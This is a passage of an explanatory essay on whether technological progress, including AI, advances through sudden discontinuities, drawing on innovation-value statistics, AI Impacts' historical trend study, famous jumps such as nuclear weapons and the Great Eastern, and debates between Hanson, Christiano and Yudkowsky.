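At an exponent of 1.5, the largest 1% of advances bring more than a fifth of the value and the rest bring more than three-quarters, so progress can truthfully be described as coming from a few large steps or from many small ones. At 3, Hanson's description of steady accumulation is clearly the better one. At 1.1, that description would be misleading, because the largest one in ten thousand advances brings 43% of the value.

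Which row fits best depends heavily on what researchers measure. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) estimated exponents of 3 to 5 for citations between patents, but around 0.7 for financial returns. Among the most valuable cases, Scherer and colleagues found exponents of 1.22 and 1.36 in their drug samples and between 0.43 and 0.97 in all their other samples. So a handful of inventions could earn most of the money in a field even if its citations were spread more evenly.

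The table omits exponents below 1 because the model's average is then infinite. In practice, the average of a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because the sample eventually includes a case far larger than any before it.

### When a wide field smooths out the lumps

How well the lumps in narrow fields average out over wider ones depends on the tail exponent. If the exponent is above 2, total progress across 100 similar fields with independent advances fluctuates about a tenth as much, relative to its size, as progress in a single field. At 1.5 it fluctuates about 22% as much, and at 1.1 about 66%. Below 1, adding more fields does not reduce the relative fluctuations. With an exponent of 0.7, the total is on average only about 3.3 times the largest single advance, even when it includes many thousands of others.

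The tails may not be this heavy. *Exploring the tail of patented invention value distributions* (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 1997) found that a lognormal curve fitted the German patents better than a Pareto one, and *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1996) reached a similar conclusion for university royalties, drugs and start-ups. Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the overall shape looks lognormal but argue that the extreme end is heavier. This matters because a lognormal distribution has a finite average, so the lumps eventually average out over enough cases.

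But it can take a very large number of inventions for differences in their value to average out. On the curve that Radicchi and colleagues fitted to citations, an average over about 270 papers is typically within 10% or so of the true mean. On a lognormal curve where the top 10% hold 88% of the value, as with the German patents, the same precision takes about 42,000 inventions. The whole economy may well produce that many useful inventions in a few years, but a single industry often will not. So world output can grow smoothly even if progress in any one industry is very lumpy.

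All of these calculations assume that the advances are independent, so they do not cover the kind of advance that foom needs.

### What do citations and profits measure?

Hanson noticed a weakness in his own test within weeks. On 24 March he added a note saying that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. If the best paper of the year in every field got 1,000 citations and the second best got 500, whether the best was a slight improvement or a revolution, the curves would match across fields however much the fields differed in lumpiness. Hanson thought it would be surprising if citations worked this way, and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields before he took the idea seriously.

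It may be less surprising than he thought. A paper can cite even a revolutionary result only once, so the number of later papers limits how many citations that result can get. Fortunato and colleagues also describe cumulative advantage, in which papers that already have many citations attract more, so a small early lead can become a large one. Citations may therefore understate the biggest advances and exaggerate the differences between ordinary ones.

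Three days later Hanson added that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant, and asked whether patent value was more unequally distributed in computing. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* describes economist Mark Schankerman's 1998 study of four groups of technologies. In all four, most patents had very little value, but value rose especially sharply towards the top among mechanical and electronics patents. So the lumpiness of value seems to vary between technologies, though electronics patents from that period are only weak evidence about modern AI.

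Profits are also an imperfect measure of technical progress. A modest invention can earn a fortune in a large market, and luck can multiply its value long after the technical work is done. Among the public companies that Scherer and colleagues followed, the exponent for the most valuable quarter fell from 1.25 at the end of 1987 to 0.72 at the end of 1995, which means their values became more unequal. Companies seldom go public before they have shown that at least one product works, so much of this inequality arose after the initial invention. Share prices moved roughly at random from month to month, and many small random gains and losses, multiplied together, produce a lognormal distribution. The risk that projects fail cannot explain the inequality by itself. In a simulation that included only the chances of technical and commercial success, the top 10% of firms earned just 24% of the profits.

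A large payoff can also depend on many small improvements by other people. Hanson told AI Impacts that big insights usually need many small complementary ones before they work well, which spreads their effects over time. He recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the largest jumps in performance made up a small part of the total gain. But adding the last missing piece can also cause a sudden jump. A reader of his 2018 post gave the example of the first atomic bomb, which raised the yield from zero to about 22 kilotons in one step.

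## How often have earlier technologies jumped ahead of trend?

AI Impacts looked at performance itself, which shows the size of an advance more directly than citations or profits do. Between 2015 and 2020 it collected historical data on measures such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, then counted how often a new record arrived many years ahead of the previous trend.

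### How the researchers measured a jump

AI Impacts' researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Many came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a bounty, according to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers found others by searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They had not yet investigated about fifty of the suggestions when they wrote up the method.

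The researchers had to choose a measure for each technology. A better cotton gin, the machine that removes seeds from cotton, might change the amount a worker can gin in a day, the cost of ginning, or the number of injuries. They chose mostly based on which records they could find and which measures seemed likely to contain a jump. They left out measures that hardly anyone cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because those can jump for uninteresting reasons.

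To decide how each trend would have continued, they assumed a straight line or exponential growth unless the data very clearly followed some other curve, and leaned towards exponential growth in doubtful cases. They calculated the old rate of progress as the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch they had chosen, without fitting a line through the points in between. They kept the old rate after one surprising jump, but usually started a new trend after two in a row, concluding that progress had sped up.

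The size of a discontinuity depends on the curve used to extend the past trend. In the earlier example, a rise from 600 to 800 units in five years was a 95-year discontinuity because the old trend was a straight line, rising by 2 units a year. If the old trend had been exponential, growing by a third of one percent a year (also 2 units at a level of 600), the same gain would have taken about 86 years, making the discontinuity about 81 years.

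The researchers subtract the time that actually passed, so a field that makes no progress for a century and then a century's worth at once has a discontinuity of zero, though people living through it might well call the change sudden.

### What they found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It counts events separately from discontinuities because one event can cause several. For example, a faster ship may set records for carrying both passengers and messages.

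| | All of at least 10 years | Large (at least 100 years) | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Only 20 of the 88 discontinuities were robust. The other 68 were in trends so noisy, short or sparse that a point far from the line was not very surprising.

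*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities. They are the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. Four of the ten come from three measures of speed for crossing the Atlantic.

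The researchers found no robust discontinuity for some famous inventions, including the printing press (measured by book prices) and penicillin (measured by American syphilis deaths). The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables also rose fairly smoothly.

Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. These figures include jumps that were not robust:

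| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with any jump | Trends with a large jump | Large jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The measures of product performance are closest to what people wanted from the product, and none of the six had a large jump. This fits Hanson's view that jumps occur mostly in narrow measures, though six trends is a very small sample. Grace also had three measures of overall value, which take costs into account, and none had a discontinuity. But good data on value are hard to find, so she may have missed some.

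Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes of pace. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

### One year in a thousand, one-seventh of the progress

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, yet about 14% of its progress came from these discontinuities.

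Both figures can be true because one is a share of years and the other a share of progress. Suppose a measure rises by one unit a year for 1,000 years, and one invention adds another 163 units in a single year. The jump happens in 0.1% of the years but accounts for 163 of the 1,163 units, or 14% of the progress.

The yearly figure is better for estimating the chance of a jump within a fixed period. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in the next thirty years is about 3%. Grace treats the 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large robust discontinuity, however long the field takes to get there. That makes it more useful for judging whether AI will reach a particular level, such as human ability, through a jump.

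The case for early control work is mainly about how AI will pass a dangerous level, so 14% is the better starting point. The yearly figure could also be far too low for a fast-moving field. If jumps depend on how much progress a field makes, a field that makes as much progress in ten years as others make in 300 would have about a 3% chance of a jump each year.

Neither number describes a typical trend, because most trends had no large robust jump, and in those that did, such jumps accounted for 38% of the progress on average. The yearly rate also depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts got 0.1% by averaging the rates of the separate trends. Its rate is only about 0.02% when the years of all the trends are pooled, because some records go back thousands of years and have little early data.

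On the whole, these results favour Hanson's view. Even in trends that the researchers picked because they might jump, about six-sevenths of the progress did not come from jumps. But Grace moved slightly away from Hanson's view after seeing the results. She had expected large jumps to be rarer, and changed her mind partly because the team kept finding them where it wasn't looking.

### How far to trust the numbers

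AI Impacts regards the 32% as something like an upper bound for technology in general because of how it picked its trends. The bound is rough, since AI Impacts studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps at other times. Many of the records are also unreliable. Grace would not be surprised if closer work added or removed one or two of the ten events, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

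The measured size of a jump can depend more on the curve assumed for the earlier trend than on any error in the data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the Great Eastern, launched in 1858, with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because its researchers had no long record for ships in general. If warships were growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of trend in tonnage, a measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

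The warship data also fit a hyperbola:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, and c is negative, so the denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero in about 1869, when the curve predicts infinitely large ships. A ship launched in 1858 can therefore be at most 11 years early, however big it is, and the Great Eastern's lead falls from about 400 years to 11 in tonnage and 13 in weight. The smaller jumps among the warships all drop below ten years. The hyperbola had to fail eventually, but until then it described the growth of warships well. When a trend is already rising steeply, even a very large jump can get a very low score.

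The Great Eastern was four centuries ahead at the old pace of progress, but shipbuilders exceeded its length of 211 metres after 41 years, according to the forecaster Nuño Sempere's own analysis in *Discontinuous Progress*. The discontinuity scale does not measure how long rivals actually take to catch up, which would matter more in a race between AI developers.

The base rate also leaves out measures that go from zero to one, such as the number of scooters when someone builds the first. AI Impacts deals with these separately. Every measure that starts at zero does this once, so counting these cases would make jumps look universal. The rule is sensible, but it excludes one worry about AI, that a system might gain an ability no earlier system had at all.

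### A less selective sample

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read briefly about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had jumped ahead of trend, without collecting performance data. He concluded that 19 probably had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not.

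He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the sample), including printing, aviation, radar, transistors and nuclear weapons. He then assumed that a third of the 12 would pass the test for a large robust discontinuity, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%. He rounded this to about 10%.

Earlier research by AI Impacts supports his guess. It had covered eight of his technologies, seven of which he had marked as plausible big jumps, and found three discontinuities, all large and robust. If three-sevenths of the 12 big jumps on his list were also large, robust discontinuities, the total would be about five out of 50, or 10%.

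This is much lower than 32%, as one would expect from a sample not chosen for its jumps. But the two percentages refer to different things. Aviation, for example, covers speed, range, altitude, cost and much else, and a jump in any of them could count, so the chance of a jump in one particular trend should be lower than in the whole technology. A list of technologies that Wikipedia's editors thought worth including probably also leaves out many that never became important.

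Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. He measured the time to each technology's first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start, whichever was later, and left out printing, whose jump came centuries before 1750. The average was 88 years, or roughly 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all. With a 10% chance that a technology does, the overall rate is 0.1% a year, the same as in the earlier investigation. The match may be luck. When he counted from the first mention of each technology instead, the average wait was 1,055 years, which would lower the overall rate to about 0.01% a year.

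For AI, he raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity at some point. He put the yearly chance at about 2% if there is one, or 0.6% overall. He raised the estimate partly because GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might already have been a jump, though some of his readers disputed this. He admitted that he had not made the adjustment in a principled way, and noted that the estimates might apply only while people do the research.

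He later commented on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a December 2021 debate whose participants kept mentioning a base rate of 5%. He objected that his own rate for big discontinuities was much higher. Much of this gap depends on what counts as big, since his figure falls from 24% to about 10% under the stricter test.

### Evidence from outside the project

Economists and management researchers have written about technological discontinuities for decades, often using case studies of industries such as cement and airlines. Some define a discontinuous innovation as one that could improve performance five to ten times or cut costs by 30–50%. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) reviews this literature and concludes that no known results demonstrate statistically reliable discontinuities in performance. Jumps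 may still have occurred, since this conclusion is about how carefully researchers had looked for them.

There seems to be no full replication of the 38-trend study. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) is the closest thing to a large-scale test since then. It used about 1.74 million records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, it tracked the level reached by the best 1% of each year's products. It counted an advance whenever the highest level so far rose by at least 26% from one year with usable data to the next.

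For the 29 abilities M'Hamdi and Jeong studied most closely, 78% of the bursts of progress lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year's gain made up 79% of the total on average, compared with a third if progress had been even. Some of the difference comes from choosing periods that start with a big gain, but probably not all of it. M'Hamdi and Jeong also cite a 2005 study by Sood and Tellis of 14 technologies, in which performance rose in steps with long flat stretches between them.

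Progress in electronic components looks quite lumpy from year to year. But these lumps are tiny compared with the Great Eastern's jump in ship size, so progress can come in steps and still stay close to its long-run trend. If a component's performance doubles every two years, a sudden 1.26-fold improvement would put it only eight months ahead of trend, far short of a ten-year discontinuity.

Grace's work has become a standard source of base rates for AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses it to argue that large jumps are rare in fields where people try hard to make progress. Like Hanson, the paper argues that jumps in narrow areas tend to average out, and it adds that researchers solve the easiest problems first. It acknowledges that a large enough paradigm shift could bring new subproblems and a different rate of progress. It is less certain that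 effort makes jumps rarer, since Grace lists this among the questions her data might answer but had not yet answered.

### Smooth to whom?

Some critics doubt that continuity is worth measuring. They argue that anyone who searches enough archives can find some quantity that rose smoothly before almost any upheaval. One reader of Sempere's post asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. European shipbuilders may have seen a series of small improvements, but the people their ships reached encountered all of those improvements at once.

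A similar argument took place in the comments on a follow-up post from AI Impacts. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* reported that rapid progress just before a famous invention often accounted for most or all of the supposed jump. A commenter objected that the atomic bomb mattered because nuclear reactions release about a million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and that it looked ordinary only when measured by explosive power per dollar. By such a loose standard, the commenter argued, even a hard takeoff would count as smooth, because each version of a self-improving AI might be only modestly better than the one before. The author replied that he was describing what usually happens, not proposing a law. He thought the bomb was an exception, and one that should make people more worried about AGI.

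The critics are right that no evidence could refute the claim that some smooth measure always exists. Their case is weaker against the counts in the 38-trend study, where the researchers set a threshold of 100 years and found 39 discontinuities that passed it. But the researchers chose what to measure partly by what data they could find, and other choices would have changed the counts.

The post *Continuity assumptions* argues that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress matters in practice. When progress is continuous, the people overseeing AI can notice that some critical quantity is rising more and more steeply and slow down or stop for a while, which they usually can't do if it jumps. An AI developer that tracks its own systems closely might get this warning while a government that sees only finished products does not, so progress that looks smooth to the developer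 could still surprise the government.

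## What caused the largest jumps, and could anyone see them coming?

A jump is easier to prepare for if people can see it coming, and that depends largely on its cause. The causes varied among the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities. Grace suggests explanations for most of these events, often more than one, so the last column of this table is partly a matter of judgment.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | Most likely main cause |
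|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 | Ambition |
| Transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 and 1,335 | Threshold |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 | Ambition |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unusual military aim |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Threshold |
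| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 | New design theory, valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 | New physical effect |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | Threshold |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | Unexpected discovery |

### A new physical effect

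Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, explosives went from about half the power of TNT per unit of weight to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That was a jump of about eleven doublings, which would have taken over five thousand years at the earlier pace of two doublings per thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives an estimate of about 7,000 years. The first nuclear weapons brought no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, however.

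In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) guesses at why the gap was so large. Matter typically stores about a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy per kilogram. Nothing falls in the thousandfold range between the most energetic chemical store and the least energetic nuclear one, so engineers had no intermediate explosive to build first. A bomb also needs a critical mass of material to sustain a chain reaction. And the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 money on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

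Physicists had some warning of the jump, though it could not have been predicted from the history of explosives. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In January 1939 scientists at Columbia University ran the first American fission experiment, and by 1940 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France had applied for patents on uses of atomic energy, including explosive charges. A few specialists therefore had five to twelve years' notice. Grace adds that people seem to have understood the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, which left little time between the idea and the full-sized project.

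### A threshold on another dimension

Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic non-stop in 1919. Their flight took around 16 hours, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* counts it as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

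Aircraft speeds rose gradually before the jump in the Atlantic record. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners averaged by 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Aircraft kept getting faster for the next sixteen years, but the Atlantic record didn't reflect any of those gains until aircraft could fly far enough to cross, and then it reflected all of them at once.

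The same kind of jump can happen whenever a fast-improving technology has to meet some other requirement before it can compete. The old technology holds the record until then, and the size of the jump is the gap between the two when the new one qualifies. Without the range requirement, aircraft would have overtaken ships smoothly, and the record would have started to rise faster from that point.

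The missile jump was larger partly because of the physics. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so to go farther it must start faster. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least launch speed, has a speed over the ground of

ground speed = √(g × range / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For 1,600 miles, or about 2,575 kilometres, this gives about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' list of jumps before the missile, the Lockheed Constellation of 1945, flew at 288 knots. A missile that could only just cross the Atlantic would therefore have been more than twenty times as fast. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots and cut the trip from Moscow to New York from about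 14 hours to 24 minutes.

Grace points out that someone following both trends could have forecast this. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the formula gives the speed a rocket would need. Another sign came in 1942, when the German V-2 rocket reached an altitude of 85 kilometres, far above any aircraft. American air force leaders in the 1940s saw the potential of intercontinental missiles but had a reason to play it down. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*, they regarded missiles as a challenge to the manned bomber and insisted that missiles would supplement aircraft without replacing them.

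The transatlantic telegraph is a similar case, since telegraphs already worked on land and the difficulty was getting a cable across the ocean. The 1858 cable could send a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the jump of two thousand years was only for short messages.

### An unexpected discovery

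Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first one discovered, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, or 4.2 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. Over the following decades researchers found others that worked at higher temperatures, raising the record by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1957 three physicists published BCS theory, which explained the effect. Physicists took it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

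In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. That temperature was only 26 years ahead of trend, but the greater surprise was that a ceramic could superconduct at all. The next year a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the old trend. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

Before 1986, studying the accepted theory would have made someone more confident that the jump could not happen. For about a year after the first ceramic, an alert physicist might have guessed that better ones would follow. Grace wonders whether the least surprising material came first for a good reason. She guesses that people found many unremarkable materials and only remember those that came before something more exciting.

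Nuclear weapons also followed a major discovery in basic science, but such discoveries may not be especially likely to cause jumps. Grace estimates from a quick look at one list that the twentieth century had about 70 of similar importance, and few of them immediately gave people a new ability.

### Unusual ambition

The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. Its owners meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough traffic on that route. On its maiden voyage an explosion killed six people. When it hit a rock, no American dry dock was large enough to repair it. It ran at a loss for years, until a new company bought it and used it to lay telegraph cables, including the second one across the Atlantic.

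The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, sending its shells about 25 miles up. The shells were small, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. The German army wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier, but nobody had wanted one enough to accept its drawbacks. If so, the jump reflects the army's aims more than a sudden advance in gunnery.

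Jumps of this kind are hard to predict from past records because they depend on whether someone decides to build something extreme. People may still have plenty of warning once work begins. Anyone could have watched the Great Eastern's hull being built beside the Thames, though the targets of a secret weapon would have much less warning.

Determined people can also change the date of a jump without changing its size much. Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a transatlantic telegraph cable, put in a lot of his own money and kept raising more after failures. Grace thinks he may have brought fast communication between the continents forward by years.

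### Famous inventions that left little trace

Penicillin was an obvious candidate for a jump in the treatment of syphilis, but it doesn't seem to have caused a clear one. American deaths from the disease were already falling, and they began falling fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well in patients who took it, and penicillin's main advantage may have been that it was much less unpleasant. AI Impacts looked for a jump in the total burden of treatment, including side effects, and found no clear one, but it had only rough qualitative evidence.

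Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, but the records are too poor to be sure. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to have made far larger jumps, though missing data could explain those jumps. American cotton production was growing very fast before Whitney's gin and kept growing at about the same pace afterwards. People kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

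The printing press seems to have made books much cheaper, but prices had apparently fallen by a similar amount after the switch from parchment to paper not long before. The press had a clearer effect on the growth of book production. The number of books produced in western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and soon began to double every 43 years.

These inventions became famous partly for benefits the measures leave out, such as sparing patients a miserable treatment. In each case, older methods also did much of the same job.

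### Jumps and faster growth

Grace found that jumps tend to come with changes in the pace of progress, and superconductors fit this pattern. After the 1987 discovery, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old rate. Pyramids also improved quickly after an early success. Within about a century of the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians had built one more than twice as tall. A likely reason is that a new kind of material or machine has had little development, so its first version is far from its best. Success also attracts people and money.

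Large jumps and faster growth are also linked mathematically, because a trend that speeds up enough can produce a large discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale even if every step along the new trend is regular. The brightness of the most intense artificial light rose by about 0.5% a year until the 1940s, and by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years. One year at the new rate brings as much progress as about 129 years at the old one. Faster growth doesn't always follow a jump, though. After building the tallest pyramid, people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years.

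The largest changes of pace affected the whole economy. In a 2000 paper, Hanson described economic history as a series of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly steady exponential growth. The modes were based first on hunting, then on farming, then on industry, and the economy grew much faster in each mode than in the one before.

No inventor owned farming or industry, because each invention gave others something to build on. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. Hanson expects AI to arrive in a similar way.

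Even a sharp acceleration of the economy might look smooth to people who measured it often enough. Suppose world output went from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every year. After one year it would be 14 years ahead of the old trend, a modest jump by AI Impacts' standard. An observer who checked only once a decade would find it 140 years ahead. Past growth figures would have given little warning of farming or industry, because both grew out of activities that were at first small parts of the economy.

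### Do large industries progress more smoothly?

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued online for several days about whether AI would develop the way technologies usually do. Christiano thought that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that when the rewards are large, many people are already doing that work. A clever newcomer can leap ahead in a field with a few hobbyists, but in an industry like semiconductors, thousands of engineers have already found the easy improvements, so one more idea seldom makes much difference.

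On this view, few people were working on flight because the first aircraft were almost useless, so the Wright brothers could surprise everyone. By the time aircraft mattered to the economy, a whole industry was improving them. Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected the figure to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. A project would then have to outdo all that accumulated work to get far ahead.

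Yudkowsky replied that a design with 95% of the right ideas may have almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as the one that succeeded, and a year before Bitcoin, no currency with most of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. He accepted that there is always some precursor, but argued that it may be too weak to earn the money that Christiano expected to attract competitors. He also thought that regulation would keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, including house building and medicine, so its early value might never appear in world output.

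Christiano regarded a jump as large as nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what was plausible for AI. He pointed out that even in that case, the country that built the bomb first already accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He thought that with a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars, the bomb would have become significantly better value than conventional weapons, but not absurdly so.

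Others in the discussion disagreed about how much we can learn from history. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, imagined people in 1800 learning that a new kind of physics would one day allow a bomb able to destroy a city. They could learn almost nothing from the history of ships and buildings about how much more destructive the bomb might be, and would learn more from even a little physics. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that new physics would be a good reason to move away from the historical base rate, but he saw no equivalent in AI, so he stayed near 5%, the figure that Sempere considered too low. Richard Ngo thought history was still useful as evidence about people, because it shows how rare great leaps of insight are and how often we exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies.

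A reader raised the more serious objection that Christiano's prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When a start-up overtakes a large company, one can always say afterwards that the start-up was in a small, neglected field of its own. Christiano answered that such successes account for a very small share of technical progress.

The historical cases partly support each side. The Great Eastern was a jump in ship size and the Paris Gun a jump in altitude, and few people were trying to maximise either for its own sake. Nuclear weapons were a jump in energy per weight, without a clear gain in value for money. These cases are roughly what Christiano would expect. But shipping companies had competed over the speed of Atlantic crossings for decades, and delivering weapons across the ocean was a military priority in the 1950s. In both, the established technology improved gradually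 until a different one overtook it. A large industry may make jumps in its own products less likely, but it does much less to prevent a jump from a neighbouring technology that is about to become capable of the same task.

### Which causes could apply to AI?

An unusually ambitious developer could cause a large jump by spending far more than its rivals on one system. This was easier when AI projects were small. Many companies can afford to raise a $10 million budget tenfold, but hardly any could do the same with $100 billion. Very large projects are also hard to hide completely because they need buildings, chips and electricity.

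The case for a jump in AI like one caused by a new physical effect depends on whether general intelligence works differently from current AI systems. Yudkowsky believes it does, mainly because of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Physicists could measure the energy in an atom before anyone built a bomb, but nobody has made a comparable measurement of how much a new AI design could gain. Such a jump therefore remains a possibility with little direct evidence.

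An unexpected discovery is easier to imagine. AI has no accepted theory that limits performance, as BCS theory seemed to for superconductors, and the superconductor case shows that even a good theory can mislead people. The first version of a surprising new method would probably not be its best, which would give some warning, but perhaps only a year.

Thresholds seem the most likely of these causes to carry over to AI. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any one ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, finishes the whole job about 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Its other skills, like the speed of early aircraft, might improve for years without much effect on who does the job, then all become useful within a short period once it is reliable enough.

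A developer that measured reliability at each step could see this coming, much as a rocket engineer could have forecast the missile jump. The date would be harder to predict, because real jobs allow some mistakes and give people a chance to correct them. Rocket engineers could use the laws of motion to calculate how fast a missile had to go to cross an ocean, but we have no similar formula for how reliable an AI must be before it can run a company.

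## Which advances in AI have been lumps?

Two of the 38 trends in the AI Impacts study tracked progress in AI, one in chess and one in image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

### Chess and image recognition

Chess programs have the longest reliable record of progress. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays them against one another on standard hardware, over thousands of games, and rates them on the Elo scale, where a given gap in points always means the same expected score. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. The biggest departure was a jump of four years' progress in 2008, because the association moved some programs to a faster computer just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings on other lists also jumped at about that time without a change in hardware,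 so the faster computer explains only part of the increase.

Ordinary chess programs improved at much the same pace before and after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Newspapers treated the win as a breakthrough, but it was a steady trend passing a level that people cared about. The Swedish list does not cover purpose-built chips like the ones Deep Blue ran on.

Other fields of computing looked similar. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, quotes a 2013 review in which Grace compared progress in hardware and algorithms across areas including chess, Go and physics simulation. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace warned that these fields had probably advanced faster than most.

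AlexNet looks more like a lump. This neural network won the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and about 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut it to 16.4%, while every other team mislabelled at least a quarter of the images.

At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, a drop of 9.4 points would have taken almost four years. It took one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives a lead of four years if the logarithm of the error rate follows a straight line, and six if its reciprocal does. All three estimates are based on only two earlier contests, and almost any kind of curve can be fitted to two points.

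The ideas behind AlexNet were mostly old. It was a convolutional network, a type researchers had been training since the 1980s. Its makers used graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. AlexNet changed the direction of the field, but its makers' lead was short. Rivals could buy the same processors, and most entrants in the next year's contest also used deep convolutional networks.

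### AlphaGo Zero

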